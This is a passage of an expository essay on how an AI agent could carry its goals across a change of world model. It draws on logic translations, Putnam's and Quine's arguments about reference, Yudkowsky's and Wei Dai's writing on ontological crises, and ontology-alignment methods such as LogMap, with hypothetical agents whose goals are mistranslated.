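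| From | To | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| OWL | First-order logic | Subinstitution |
| First-order logic | F-logic, an object-oriented extension of it | Subinstitution |
| First-order logic with sorts | First-order logic without sorts | Subinstitution with background axioms |
| Relational database schemas | First-order logic with sorts | Subinstitution with background axioms |
| Common Logic | CASL, a specification language with induction | Subinstitution with background axioms |
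| CASL | Higher-order logic | Subinstitution with background axioms |
| First-order logic | Common Logic | Exact and model-expansive |
| RDF, the web's language of three-part statements | OWL | Exact and model-expansive |
| OWL | F-logic, directly | Model-expansive |

Common Logic, an international standard, allows a predicate to take any number of arguments, so "bonded" can hold of two atoms and also of three. When β recovers a first-order structure from a Common Logic structure, it keeps only the pairs. Many Common Logic structures therefore give the same first-order structure, which is why this translation is not a subinstitution. A goal about pairs of atoms loses nothing, because it doesn't depend on the differences between those Common Logic structures.

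Translating through an intermediate logic can preserve more than translating directly. *LoLa* (Lange, Mossakowski and Kutz), a machine-readable catalogue of these languages and translations, points out that going from OWL to F-logic through first-order logic gives a subinstitution, while the direct translation is only model-expansive. An agent that translated its goal directly would keep the goal's entailments but might be unable to translate the goal in parts.

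Most arrows in the graph lead towards richer languages. For the opposite direction, Lange and colleagues describe projections, which discard whatever the target language cannot express. The projection from first-order logic to propositional logic drops every predicate that takes an argument. "Carbon" takes one and "bonded" takes two, so the projection would remove the diamond goal entirely.

Translating first-order logic back into OWL also loses information, and no program can avoid this. OWL is decidable, meaning a program can always determine whether a sentence follows from a theory, but first-order logic is not. If a program could translate every first-order sentence faithfully into OWL, it could pass the result to an OWL reasoner and so decide first-order logic, which is impossible. Fernandes cites the general result that no program can faithfully translate an undecidable logic into a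 decidable one.

A particular goal may still be expressible in the poorer language. OWL can state how many members of a class something is related to, so it can define the class of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four carbon atoms. An agent moving to OWL should therefore check whether its goal can be expressed there, since the translation may lose only sentences the goal doesn't use.

One could avoid losing information by translating everything into higher-order logic. Mossakowski and Kutz think this makes little sense in practice, because specialised tools work only on the smaller languages. Similarly, an agent that did this would keep the meaning of its goal but could no longer count on a program to determine whether a plan guarantees that goal.

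Biomedical researchers widely used the ontology language OBO, with working editors and reasoners, while its semantics was only informal. They later gave it a formal semantics by translating it into OWL, but dropped some constructs, such as "being necessarily false", because nobody could say clearly enough what these meant. An agent's designers might have to drop parts of a goal for the same reason, though doing so changes what the agent will do.

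### Why faithfulness is too lax a test

The 2009 criterion treats one logic as no more expressive than another if the first has a faithful translation into the second. In *The ubiquity of conservative translations*, Jeřábek (2011) proves that any logic with countably many sentences, in which each conclusion depends on finitely many premises, has a faithful translation into classical propositional logic. First-order logic meets both conditions, so by this criterion propositional logic would be just as expressive, which hardly any logician would accept.

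Jeřábek's construction lists the old sentences and translates them one at a time. The translation of the *n*th sentence is

$$\beta_n=\gamma_n\vee(p_n\wedge\delta_n)$$

The variable $p_n$ does not appear in any earlier translation. The formula $\gamma_n$ is true where the earlier sentences on the list force the *n*th to be true, and $\delta_n$ is true where they do not rule it out. Where they neither force it nor rule it out, $p_n$ determines the translation's truth value. If a program can decide what follows from what in the old logic, a program can also compute the translation, but Jeřábek's bound on its length is doubly exponential in the length of the original.

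An agent could translate a goal about diamonds this way and keep every entailment between its old sentences. But the construction translates each sentence as a whole, without translating the word "carbon", and it needs no map between structures. So if the agent's new world model already used the variable $p_7$ for "it is raining", the translated goal might depend on whether it is raining.

PDL is an exception to this ubiquity because some of its conclusions need infinitely many premises. Classical logic also has no faithful translation into the logic of paradox, which allows a sentence to be both true and false. Jeřábek concludes that the mere existence of a faithful translation is not useful evidence of how two logics are related. Mossakowski and colleagues had seen part of the problem and left open how to exclude translations that flatten the structure of sentences.

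Fernandes calls their criterion "too lax" and proposes three tests for any replacement. First, the new logic's connectives must be able to express everything the old logic's connectives can. Second, a trivial logic must not count as more expressive than a non-trivial one, nor a decidable logic as more expressive than an undecidable one, and the new logic must retain some form of the rule that links "ψ follows from φ" to "if φ, then ψ". Third, the expressiveness relation must be transitive and must not make all logics equal.

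The replacement keeps the two-way condition and also requires a clause for each connective that builds the translation of a compound sentence from the translations of its parts. Helper translations may depend on context. Kolmogorov's translation has this form, but Valery Glivenko's puts one double negation in front of the whole sentence and leaves its parts unchanged. Fernandes has defined the condition only for propositional logics, so it does not yet cover phrases such as "every atom" or "exactly four neighbours".

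The replacement also rules out using a map between structures. This restriction suits a comparison of logics better than it suits an agent, which needs the map β because it calculates utilities from structures. For a goal, it would make more sense to require both a comorphism and clauses that follow the structure of sentences.

Fernandes (2025), in *Comparing Expressiveness of Logics Defined within Different Classes of Models*, returns to maps between structures and finds that their direction matters. A map from old structures to new ones allows translations that preserve truth values only because the map builds those values into the new structures. For example, modal logic has sentences of the form "necessarily φ", which are true in a possible world if φ is true in every world accessible from it. One can translate such a sentence into classical logic as "φ and δ", where δ is a new variable,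 and define the map so that δ is true wherever "necessarily φ" was true. A comorphism's map β runs from new structures to old ones, so it would have to reconstruct the accessibility relation between worlds from a list of truth values, which is impossible.

Fernandes shows that if a translation may add a computable set of background axioms, one can again give every old sentence its own variable and write the old logic's rules into the axioms. This generalises the theoroidal translation that kept the distinction between false and refuted rumours. That translation preserves truth, but the agent's goal then depends on a variable that nothing outside the axioms connects to refutation. The agent would still need something in its new world model, such as a record of who refuted what, to determine whether the variable is true.

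## When truth is preserved but reference is not

A translation can preserve the truth value of every sentence and still change which things a goal is about. Reference is the relation between a word and what it stands for. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that knowing the truth value of every sentence in a language is not enough to determine what its words refer to.

### Three objects and a permutation

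Suppose a room contains a diamond in a vault, a piece of glass on a shelf and a stick of chalk on the floor. The glass is the heaviest of the three and the diamond the lightest. The old vocabulary has three names, the predicates "diamond" and "in the vault", and the relation "harder than". Now reinterpret every word by putting the glass in place of the diamond, the chalk in place of the glass and the diamond in place of the chalk:

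| Old word | Intended reference | Reference after the permutation |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | The diamond | The glass |
| Beta | The glass | The chalk |
| Gamma | The chalk | The diamond |
| diamond | The diamond | The glass |
| in the vault | The diamond | The glass |
| harder than | Diamond over glass, diamond over chalk, glass over chalk | Glass over chalk, glass over diamond, chalk over diamond |

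"Alpha is a diamond" is true in both columns, and "Beta is in the vault" is false in both. "Every diamond is harder than Gamma" is true in the first column because diamond is harder than chalk, and true in the second because the last row reinterprets "harder than" so that the relation holds between the glass and the diamond, in that order. No sentence in this vocabulary changes its truth value, because truth here depends only on which names fall under which predicates and relations, and the permutation preserves that pattern.

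Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, ends with an exchange of this kind between cats and dogs, and Putnam's book *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) proves the general result. The wider argument has four steps:

1. Only the use of words can fix their reference, unless the mind has some unexplained power to grasp things directly.
2. Use imposes two kinds of constraint. The sentences must include those that an ideal science would accept, and they must agree with everything that anyone observes or measures.
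3. Unintended interpretations meet both constraints.
4. Use, understood in this way, therefore does not fix reference.

The third step needs care because observation fixes what some words refer to. Putnam first lets words like "red" and "touches" keep their usual application to observable things and varies only what other words, such as "electron", refer to. He then repeats the argument with only sensations fixed, so the reference of "cat" and "dog" varies too. This second version applies to an agent whose only fixed points are its sensor readings.

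Putnam's target was metaphysical realism, the view that the world is as it is regardless of how anyone describes it, so even an ideal theory might be false. He did not conclude that nobody can talk about cats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* states his argument as a dilemma in which realists must accept one of two seemingly absurd claims, either that a theory could pass every conceivable test and still be false, or that what "cat" refers to is massively indeterminate.

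Whether a permutation damages a goal depends on how many of the agent's words and possible states it covers. If the agent applies the same exchange of referents to all its words in every possible state, "the number of diamonds in the vault" has the same value in each state as before, and the agent ranks its actions as before. In a similar case from Putnam's 1981 book, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in any world that contains both a cat on some mat and a cherry on some tree. Putnam chooses the references in other worlds so that "a cat is on a mat" is true in exactly the same worlds as before. An agent whose goal is to make that sentence true would still put a cat on a mat.

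An agent is less safe if it has checked its translation only against the present state of the world. In the room, it could translate "diamond" as "glass", "in the vault" as "on the shelf" and "harder than" as "heavier than", and change the names to match. Every old sentence would keep its current truth value, but if told to put more diamonds in the vault, the agent would stack glass on the shelf. De Blanc's method compares what the two models predict after each action, so it would probably expose this mistake, but it cannot distinguish states that behave identically.

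### Quine's field linguist

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) reaches a related conclusion by considering translation. A linguist is studying a language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist then asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes when the speaker agrees or disagrees. If the answers match those an English speaker would give to "Rabbit?", the two one-word sentences have the same stimulus meaning.

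Two translations that make the same sentences true may still refer to different things. A linguist translating an unfamiliar language could take "gavagai" to apply to rabbits, to brief stages in the life of a rabbit, to undetached rabbit parts, or to the single scattered object that all rabbits make up. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part of one. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but must first translate "the same". A linguist who prefers stages can translate it as "belongs to the same rabbit as", and the answers will fit that translation too.

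A permutation changes what words refer to but leaves the sentences unchanged. Quine's main thesis is about whole sentences, and it holds that two translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, yet give translations of the same sentence that are not even loosely equivalent. In a passage from *Pursuit of Truth* (1990) that EncycloSearch quotes, Quine calls this the serious thesis, stronger than indeterminacy of reference.

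The difference matters for an agent's goals. Suppose an agent wants as many gavagai as possible. If it adjusts its counting words along with "gavagai", it will breed rabbits on any of these readings that let it count rabbits. If it keeps its own way of counting, it could get more rabbit stages by keeping one rabbit alive longer. Both problems disappear once the meaning of the whole sentence is fixed. Under the stronger thesis, two equally good translation manuals could give the agent goals that come true in different situations, and nothing in the speakers' behaviour would favour either manual.

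The rabbit example supports only the weaker thesis. Quine also limits the stronger one, accepting that sentences closely tied to what people can sense leave less room for divergence. A goal about visible rabbits is therefore safer than one about electrons.

### Causes, natural kinds and use

One reply is that causal history fixes reference. Saul Kripke and Putnam had argued that people can refer to someone without knowing any description that picks that person out. Somebody introduces the name, and later speakers intend to use it for whatever earlier speakers meant. In a later version of this view, a term refers to the dominant source of the beliefs that contain it. To apply this, an agent would have to keep a record of the encounters from which it learned "diamond" and use its new world model to work out what caused them.

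The agent would then have to choose among the causes, because the dominant source of most people's beliefs about electrons may well be textbooks rather than electrons, as Putnam notes. His more general objection is that a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory", because a permutation can reinterpret the word "causes" too. This was a change from his earlier realism, which had stressed that different theories can refer to the same things, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*.

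Lewis (1984) replies in *Putnam's Paradox* that a causal constraint requires words to actually stand in the right causal relation to things. He argues that the objection rests on confusing this with the weaker requirement that the sentence "words stand in the right causal relation to things" come out true on some interpretation.

Lewis seems right about what could fix reference, but an agent in an ontological crisis has to apply the constraint as well as satisfy it. If it has stored the sentence "diamonds are whatever caused these readings", it must translate "caused" into its new ontology before it can use the sentence. A sample diamond in a drawer is more robust because it remains the same object whatever the agent believes. The agent still has to find the drawer in its new model, however.

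A sample also doesn't settle which other things the word applies to. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'", Putnam proposed that a word like "water" applies to whatever shares the samples' underlying nature. If the rivers of a distant planet contained a different chemical that looked and tasted like water, its inhabitants' word for it would refer to that chemical, even if they thought about it exactly as we think about water. An agent could use its new theory to work out what its samples have in common. A natural diamond contains both carbon-12 and carbon-13, which favours "six protons" as the meaning of "Carbon", but only if the designers meant every atom in the sample to count.

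Lewis looks to the things themselves. Some classes follow real similarities in nature, and others are arbitrary jumbles. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions that connects them to these. The right interpretation strikes the best balance between natural referents and true beliefs. One could turn this into a rule for an agent, which would choose the interpretation *I* with the lowest score

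$$S(I)=\ell(I)+\lambda\,e(I)$$

where ℓ is the total length of the definitions in fundamental terms, *e* is the number of old beliefs that come out false, and λ sets the exchange rate. Lewis gives no exchange rate and says that the terms of trade are vague. The agent would also have to trust its new physics to identify the fundamental properties.

The rule would exclude most permutations, because they turn ordinary relations into long lists of exceptions. It might not exclude the one in the room example, where "glass", "on the shelf" and "heavier than" are all fairly natural. That permutation depends on a coincidence of weights, and such coincidences become rarer as the old vocabulary grows.

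Lewis accepts that some indeterminacy would remain. Rabbit stages and parts seem only a little less natural than rabbits, if at all. Lewis also cites Hartry Field's example of mass in Newton's physics, which has two imperfect successors in relativity. Relativistic mass increases with speed, but rest mass does not. An agent that wanted to maximize a probe's mass might accelerate it if it took "mass" to mean relativistic mass, but would gain nothing by doing so if it took "mass" to mean rest mass.

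Putnam's own solution rejects the idea that a language could have a complete use and still lack an interpretation. On this view, understanding "cat" means knowing how to check whether something is a cat, and an interpretation on which "cat" refers to dogs is unintended because we don't use the word for dogs. Bas van Fraassen likewise holds that the paradox disappears once we consider how people use a language, and that Lewis's natural classes are unnecessary.

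An agent that followed this approach would keep using its old tests for diamond, such as scratching and spectroscopy, after its model of physics changed. But the tests cover only the situations they were designed for. And if a goal's meaning consists of ways to check it, a goal about a diamond in a permanently sealed box may have no content. Putnam accepts that some facts are "soft" and depend partly on people's interests. This is harder to accept for a designer who has to leave the agent unsupervised than for a philosopher of language.

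### When two theories are equivalent

Philosophers of science ask when two theories are the same theory in different words. If they are, one might expect a goal stated in one to have a definite counterpart in the other.

The stricter standard is definitional equivalence. One may add new symbols to each theory if each symbol is explicitly defined in that theory's existing terms, as Carbon12 was. The theories are definitionally equivalent if the enlarged theories have exactly the same consequences.

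Definitions of this kind cannot add a new sort of object. Weatherall (2018), in *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics*, therefore calls definitional equivalence arguably too strong and describes Barrett and Halvorson's weaker standard, Morita equivalence. This standard also lets a theory define new sorts from old ones. A new sort may contain the members of an old sort that satisfy some formula, the members of two sorts together, pairs of objects, or classes of objects that count as the same. Barrett and Halvorson show in *Morita Equivalence* (2015) that definitional equivalence implies Morita equivalence, but not the reverse.

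The following two theories are equivalent only in the weaker sense. The first has one sort, stones, with the predicates Diamond and Glass. Its axioms are that every stone is exactly one of the two and that there is at least one of each. The second has a sort for diamonds and a sort for pieces of glass, with no predicates or axioms, and follows the usual convention that no sort is empty. We can extend the first theory by defining separate sorts for the diamonds and the glass stones. We can extend the second by combining its two sorts into a sort of stones and then defining the two predicates. With the maps between the sorts included, the extended theories agree.

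A goal in the first theory has a counterpart in the second. "As many diamonds as possible" becomes a goal about the size of the diamond sort, and "every stone" becomes "every diamond and every piece of glass". But the counterpart depends on which definitions the agent picks. The axioms treat Diamond and Glass alike, so matching Diamond to the glass sort also establishes Morita equivalence. The equivalence guarantees that a good translation exists, but the agent still has to find the one its designers meant.

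Correct definitions don't protect every goal from a change of ontology. Suppose an agent wants as many objects as possible, counted over all sorts, and its world contains only three stones. If it defines a sort of ordered pairs of stones, it gains nine objects and its total rises from three to twelve, though the stones haven't changed. A goal that counts things has to specify the sort it counts.

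Equivalence is also a test that suits only some ontological crises. It works for an agent that reorganises its model to save computation, but an agent that adopts quantum physics has a theory with different consequences, and no definitions will make that theory equivalent to the old one. Weatherall adds that these standards of equivalence are hard to apply to theories without a first-order formulation.

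### Goals about things that do not exist

A term can disappear from the basic level of a theory and still refer to something. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model contains everyday objects with shapes and colours. A prankster replaces this with a model based on particle physics. The coins are still there, but the robot crashes because its utility function no longer receives the kind of input it was designed for.

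Wei Dai thinks people have not solved this problem either. In our everyday models, oneself, other people and inert matter are basic, and pain is almost a label attached to a person. When we learn physics, we keep this model and use the new formulas only for certain predictions, so we never have to decide which movements of particles are pain. Wei Dai expects this method to fail in a future where someone might have countless copies or merge into a group mind.

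A commenter on the post suggests a way to make the old goal apply to the new physics. Let *m* be the process by which the world produces an agent's old world model, and *v* the process by which that model produces a value judgement. Applied one after the other, they value any physical state *w*:

$$V(w)=v(m(w))$$

This would let the robot go back to work if it could simulate its old perception in the new physics. But the rule copies every error in *m*, so if the old robot mistook bottle caps for coins, *V* assigns value to bottle caps.

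Another commenter finds it far harder to deal with something that isn't real than with something that merely isn't fundamental. Yudkowsky's Arbital essay *Rescuing the utility function* covers both. He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. He argues that they should by default value this motion as they had valued warmth, because warmth was that motion all along. In *Ontological Crises* (2018), Bayesian Investor complains that writers on this subject typically choose cases where it is fairly obvious what people would want, and heat is such a case.

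The essay's harder example is a person who had decided that the valuable thing about heat was caloric, a fluid that scientists once thought carried it. No such fluid exists. A believer who identifies goodness with God's commands and then loses faith is in a similar position. Yudkowsky considers three responses:

| Response | Caloric | God's commands | What an agent would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the value | Stop caring about heat | Accept that nothing can fill the gap | Other goals to act on |
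| Move it to the nearest successor | Value the most similar thing, perhaps electricity | Look for the closest thing to a God | A description of the old object and a measure of similarity |
| Rebuild it from the reasons behind it | Return to the liking for warmth | Return to the moral feelings that came before the doctrine | A record of why it adopted the goal |

An agent won't drop a goal just because it learns that the goal's object probably doesn't exist. If its only goal concerns caloric and it still gives caloric a one-in-a-million chance of existing, it will, like AIXI-atomic, ignore every other possibility and act only on that one. A designer who wants the agent to pursue something else has to change its utility function, since no evidence short of certainty will make it drop the goal.

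Moving a goal to the nearest successor concept requires a measure of similarity, and that measure may be unrelated to why anyone cared about the original concept. If the original was heat, understood as a fluid that flows through objects, the nearest successor might be electricity, which wouldn't comfort someone who is cold.

Yudkowsky prefers rebuilding in both examples, since the person valued caloric or divine commands only because of a factual mistake. Consistency can't settle the choice, because an agent that has completely stopped valuing warmth and an agent that values moving particles would each want to keep its current values. Yudkowsky is addressing people who are still confused and have feelings to consult. An artificial agent whose only goal is a formula about caloric has no earlier feelings to return to, so its designers would have to supply the reasons as well as the formula.

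Wei Dai doubts that a satisfactory translation must exist. Many people dislike arbitrary moral choices, and evolution put our everyday models together so haphazardly that a principled translation may be impossible. Dai takes nihilism seriously for this reason. A commenter replies that the problem has too many solutions, since many rules would have the robot collect coins in the house it was built for. This answers the worry that no translation exists, but the choice among them could still be arbitrary.

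LessWrong's wiki treats the loss of faith as a clear case of an ontological crisis, but Wei Dai considers it a mild one at most, because the new ontology contains the same people and objects, just without gods. A commenter objects that a person who derived every obligation from God's wishes would have no obligations left, so a small change of ontology can remove a whole system of values. Wei Dai doubts that anyone really has such a system.

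Rebuilding can also discard too much. Arbital's essay notes that Christian theology seems to have contributed to opposition to slavery, partly through the belief that God created all souls equal. Someone who rejected that belief and started again from the feelings that preceded it might not arrive at equal rights. The essay therefore leaves open which explicit moral beliefs to keep. It suggests that it may be better to carry over intact the beliefs that never rested on a factual error. Its example is Alice, who believes in private property and then learns that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. She can keep her principle and treat her property as a changing set of atoms.

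## What it means to link two ontologies

Alice can keep her principle without finding a term in physics that means "mine". Many links between ontologies are similarly loose. *Three Semantics for Distributed Systems and Their Relations with Alignment Composition* (Zimmermann and Euzenat, 2006) allows a correspondence to state that two classes are equivalent, that one includes the other, that they are disjoint, or even that they are related in time or space. The terms in a correspondence may be compound, such as "man or woman". Matching systems usually give each correspondence a confidence value between 0 and 1, which the paper omits.

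A signature morphism must map every old symbol to exactly one new symbol, and it treats the two as equivalent. An ontology alignment can skip some symbols, link one symbol to several others or several to one, and state only that one class is contained in another. Zimmermann and Euzenat decided against institution theory because its morphisms express only equivalence.

An ontology alignment can leave a utility function without a definite value, because it only restricts which old structures are compatible with a new one. A signature morphism gives each new structure one reduct. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of diamonds in a vault, and its only correspondence is that every diamond is a carbon crystal. If the new model contains 12 carbon crystals in the vault, the old utility could be anything from 0 to 12, because graphite is a carbon crystal too.

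An inclusion is enough for some goals, provided it runs in the right direction. Because every diamond is a carbon crystal, an agent with a duty not to break any diamond can fulfil it by not breaking any carbon crystal, though it will be needlessly careful with graphite. An agent that wants to make a diamond needs the opposite inclusion, because making a carbon crystal is sure to achieve its goal only if every carbon crystal is a diamond.

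### One shared domain

What follows from a correspondence depends on which objects the two ontologies describe. The set of objects in a structure is its domain, and Zimmermann and Euzenat give three semantics that relate the domains differently. Codescu, Mossakowski and Kutz (2014), in *A Categorical Approach to Ontology Alignment*, apply all three to a pair of small ontologies. Ontology S has the classes Person and Child, and an individual called alex who is a person. Ontology T has the classes HumanBeing, Male and Employee, and an axiom that every male is a human being. Three correspondences link them:

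- Person is equivalent to HumanBeing.
- Alex is an instance of Male.
- Child is included in "not Employee".

The simple semantics assumes that both ontologies describe the same domain. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ interpret the two ontologies, a correspondence between $e_1$ and $e_2$ holds when $m_1(e_1)$ stands in the relation *R* to $m_2(e_2)$. Person and HumanBeing must therefore be the same set, alex must be in the set Male, and no object can be both a child and an employee.

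One can then merge everything into a single ontology, called the colimit:

1. List the symbols that appear in the correspondences.
2. Write a bridge ontology that states the correspondences as axioms. It has a single symbol, Person_HumanBeing, for the two equivalent classes.
3. Put S, T and the bridge side by side, and glue each listed symbol to its counterpart in the bridge.
4. Keep the axioms of all three.

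The result has a class Person_HumanBeing with Male as a subclass, and a class Child that shares no members with Employee. Alex is now a male person, which neither ontology could express alone.

Symbols that no correspondence links stay separate, even if they have the same name. In *Shapes of Alignments*, Kutz, Mossakowski and Codescu give the example of two ontologies that each have a class called Bank, one for rivers and one for money, and whose merger keeps both classes. Gluing can only identify symbols or keep them apart, so the bridge is needed to express other relations between them. In *Formalizing Ontology Alignment and its Operations with Category Theory*, Zimmermann, Krötzsch and colleagues first defined an alignment as two morphisms from a common source, which can glue Person to Human but cannot make Woman a subclass of Person.

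A correspondence can also settle whether a goal is achieved when that should depend on facts. Suppose an agent wants no child to have a job. In the merged ontology, the third correspondence implies that no child has one, so the agent would consider its goal achieved whatever children were doing. Whoever wrote the correspondence may have meant to explain a word, but it is also a claim about the world that is false wherever children work.

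### Separate domains

In the integrated semantics, each ontology keeps its own domain. Functions $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ map objects from these domains into a global domain, and a correspondence holds when $\gamma_1(m_1(e_1))$ stands in the relation *R* to $\gamma_2(m_2(e_2))$. Zimmermann and Euzenat give the example of two instances of Child, with different ages and heights, that represent one person at different times. An ontology that allows each individual only one height can't treat them as the same child, but the function can map both to one person in the global domain, where people have no age attribute. An agent that wants to help as many children as possible would count two in the local domain and one in the global domain.

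Codescu and colleagues assume that each local domain is part of the global one. They add the classes ThingS and ThingT for the contents of the two domains, and place every class of S under ThingS and every class of T under ThingT. "Not Employee" then becomes "in ThingT and not Employee", so every child must be in T's domain. Other objects in S can stay outside T's domain, so if S had a class of imaginary friends, T would not have to classify them.

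The contextualised semantics uses a relation *r*, rather than a global domain, to link objects in T's domain to objects in S's. Zimmermann and Euzenat used functions, but later work replaced them with relations so that an object may have several counterparts or none. A correspondence holds when $m_1(e_1)$ stands in the relation *R* to $r(m_2(e_2))$, where *r*(*X*) is the set of objects in S that have a counterpart in *X*. A person in S is then anything with at least one human being as a counterpart in T, and alex must have at least one male counterpart.

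This changes what the correspondence about children requires:

| Semantics | Domains | Requirement for children |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | One domain for both ontologies | No child is an employee |
| Integrated | Two domains inside a global one | Every child is in T's domain and is not an employee |
| Contextualised | Two domains joined by a relation | Every child has at least one counterpart that is not an employee |

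Suppose T treats one person as two objects, one during the school year and one during the summer. A child in S could then have one counterpart who attends school and another who works on a farm. The correspondence would hold under the contextualised semantics, but the goal that no child has a job would no longer be achieved automatically. Somebody would have to decide whether one working counterpart violates it.

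Codescu and colleagues add all three semantics to the Distributed Ontology Language (DOL), a language for specifying ontologies and the links between them. The user lists the correspondences and states whether the domain is single, global or contextualised. The "combine" command then specifies the colimit, which the program Hets can compute for OWL ontologies. Under mild conditions, the structures of the colimit match those of the linked ontologies one to one, so an ordinary reasoner can derive what the links imply. In *A Categorical Approach to Networks of Aligned Ontologies*, Codescu, Mossakowski and Kutz (2017) extend the method from OWL to other logics and note that the Object Management Group, an industry standards body, has adopted DOL.

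### World models that contain different objects

The simple semantics suits an agent that has relabelled the atoms it already knew about. If the old model contains atoms and the new one contains only fields, the contextualised semantics fits better, because a relation can link one atom to many parts of a field without treating any of them as the atom. *Shapes of Alignments* gives the example of one ontology that describes windows in buildings and another that describes materials. A window is not identical to its glass, so neither equivalence nor inclusion would be right, but a "consists of" relation can link each window to its materials.

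A reduct could contain only objects already in the new structure. A relation between domains removes that limit, but the correspondences may not determine the relation, so it could swap two kinds of object, as de Blanc's map could swap diamond and glass. In the 2014 version, the contextualised semantics also cannot link one ontology's relations to another's, because OWL cannot express the result. A goal about which atoms are bonded would therefore need a more expressive logic.

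In *Consistency Is Not Coherence*, Rovai (2026) had to join two real ontologies that contain different objects. The Information Exchange Standard (IES), which UK defence and security systems use, is four-dimensional, so it treats a vehicle as a region of space and time that covers the vehicle's whole existence. Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) separates things that persist, such as vehicles, from things that unfold in time, such as journeys, and has an axiom that nothing is both.

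When Rovai equated IES's class Entity with BFO's "material entity", 101 IES classes could no longer have any members. Weakening the equivalence to an inclusion still left 100 such classes. The problem disappeared when Rovai placed Entity under "history", BFO's class for the whole course of an object's existence, and added a relation from each material object to its history. An agent with a goal to keep every vehicle below ten tonnes would have to follow that relation back to the material object, since a history has no weight.

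An agent that changes its ontology twice may want to chain two ontology alignments. Zimmermann and Euzenat prove that this is sound under the simple and integrated semantics. For example, if every A is a B and every B is a C, then every A is a C. Chaining can fail under the contextualised semantics, because the direct relation between the oldest and newest domains need not agree with the two intermediate ones. If the agent defines the direct relation as the two intermediate ones applied in turn, chains of equivalences and inclusions are valid, but a conclusion that two classes are disjoint might not be, since disjoint classes in the middle ontology can share counterparts in the oldest.

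### When a valued class can have no members

An ontology alignment is coherent if every class that could have members before the merger still can afterwards. In *Logic-based assessment of the compatibility of UMLS ontology sources*, Jiménez-Ruiz, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2011) found incoherences in the UMLS Metathesaurus, a collection of medical vocabularies that experts link and check. One involves lymphokines, a group of signalling proteins. The Foundational Model of Anatomy (FMA) classifies every lymphokine as a protein. The thesaurus of the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) classifies every therapeutic lymphokine as a pharmacologic substance, and has an axiom that no pharmacologic substance is a protein, so the class of therapeutic lymphokines can have no members after the merger.

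The Metathesaurus equates FMA's Protein class with NCI's, and FMA's lymphokines with NCI's therapeutic lymphokines. In the merged ontology, a lymphokine would have to be a protein and also not be one, so there can't be any.

Suppose an agent that used FMA now uses NCI's ontology, and its goal is to test every batch of lymphokine for contamination:

$$\forall x\,\big(\mathrm{Lymphokine}(x)\rightarrow\mathrm{Tested}(x)\big)$$

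This sentence is true in every structure that the merged ontology allows, because no *x* could make it false. The agent would consider its goal met without opening a vial. If its goal were instead to produce lymphokine, it would consider that goal impossible.

A consistency check on the merged ontology does not reveal the problem, because it tests only whether some structure satisfies all the axioms, and many classes may be empty in that structure. Rovai took an expert's list of correspondences between IES and the Higher Quality Data Model (HQDM), a related four-dimensional ontology, and turned the 13 firm ones into equivalences. The merged ontology was consistent, but 100 more classes could no longer have members. One was Witness, so an agent with a duty to protect every witness would have nobody to protect.

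One correspondence caused all 100 failures. It linked IES's event participants to an HQDM class that already could not have any members because of a defect in HQDM. When Rovai linked them to a broader HQDM class instead, all 100 classes could have members again.

### When two old classes become one

Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues also propose the conservativity principle, which forbids an ontology alignment from creating new relations among the terms of either ontology. This principle is closely related to conservative extension. Testing for every possible new conclusion is too hard in practice, so programs usually check only whether one named class has become a subclass of another.

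In anatomy, the arm runs from the shoulder to the elbow, while the upper limb also includes the forearm and hand. FMA has the classes Arm and Upper_Limb, and NCI has Arm and Upper_Extremity. The Metathesaurus equates each of the two FMA classes with each of the two NCI classes. These mappings imply that FMA's Arm and Upper_Limb are equivalent, although FMA has them as separate classes.

Suppose an agent that used FMA has the goal of keeping a patient's arm still. After the merger, "arm" also includes the hand, so the agent straps down the fingers of a patient who needed only a splint above the elbow. A coherence check would not detect this error, since every class can still have members.

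*Detecting and Correcting Conservativity Principle Violations in Ontology-to-Ontology Mappings*, by Solimando, Jiménez-Ruiz and Guerrini, describes a similar case with oil industry ontologies. A matching system linked the class of exploration wellbores to both a kind of well and a kind of borehole, so anyone who asked the database for wells would also get wellbores. Solimando and colleagues add that software agents exchanging plans through an ontology alignment should not carry out highly critical tasks if the alignment violates the conservativity principle.

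Other researchers treat a new relation as possible evidence that the old ontology was incomplete, so they would add the relation to it instead of removing a correspondence. This is reasonable when the relation is a discovery, such as that two diseases have the same cause. It would be wrong for the arm, because the distinction in FMA was deliberate.

### How a program repairs an ontology alignment

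A full reasoner called HermiT needed almost 70 hours to work through the merger of FMA and NCI, and found more than 15,000 classes that could not have members. Repair programs therefore use simplified logic. Jiménez-Ruiz and Cuenca Grau (2011), in *LogMap*, describe a matching system that repairs its own proposals as it goes:

1. It writes class inclusions and correspondences as rules, such as "if lymphokine, then protein". An equivalence becomes two rules, one in each direction. Disjointness becomes a rule that two classes together imply "false".
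2. It takes the classes in turn, from the top of the hierarchy down. For each one, it assumes that the class has a member and applies the rules. If it reaches "false", the class can't have members.
3. It tries removing each correspondence rule involved, then each pair of them, and so on, until "false" no longer follows.
4. If several removals of the smallest size work, it chooses the one with the lowest confidence.

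The check takes time proportional to the number of rules, but it can miss contradictions that depend on parts of OWL the rules leave out. LogMap treats an equivalence as two separate inclusions, so it can delete one and keep the other.

For FMA's lymphokines, removing either of two rules is enough. One is "if FMA protein, then NCI protein", and the other is "if lymphokine, then therapeutic lymphokine". If LogMap removes the protein rule, lymphokines and therapeutic lymphokines remain equivalent and both classes can have members. If it removes the lymphokine rule, the reverse rule still makes every therapeutic lymphokine a lymphokine and therefore a protein, so NCI's class stays empty until LogMap removes something else. Suppose it removes that reverse rule too:

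| Repair | What the merged ontology implies | What the agent must test |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the protein rule | Lymphokines are exactly the therapeutic lymphokines | Therapeutic lymphokines only |
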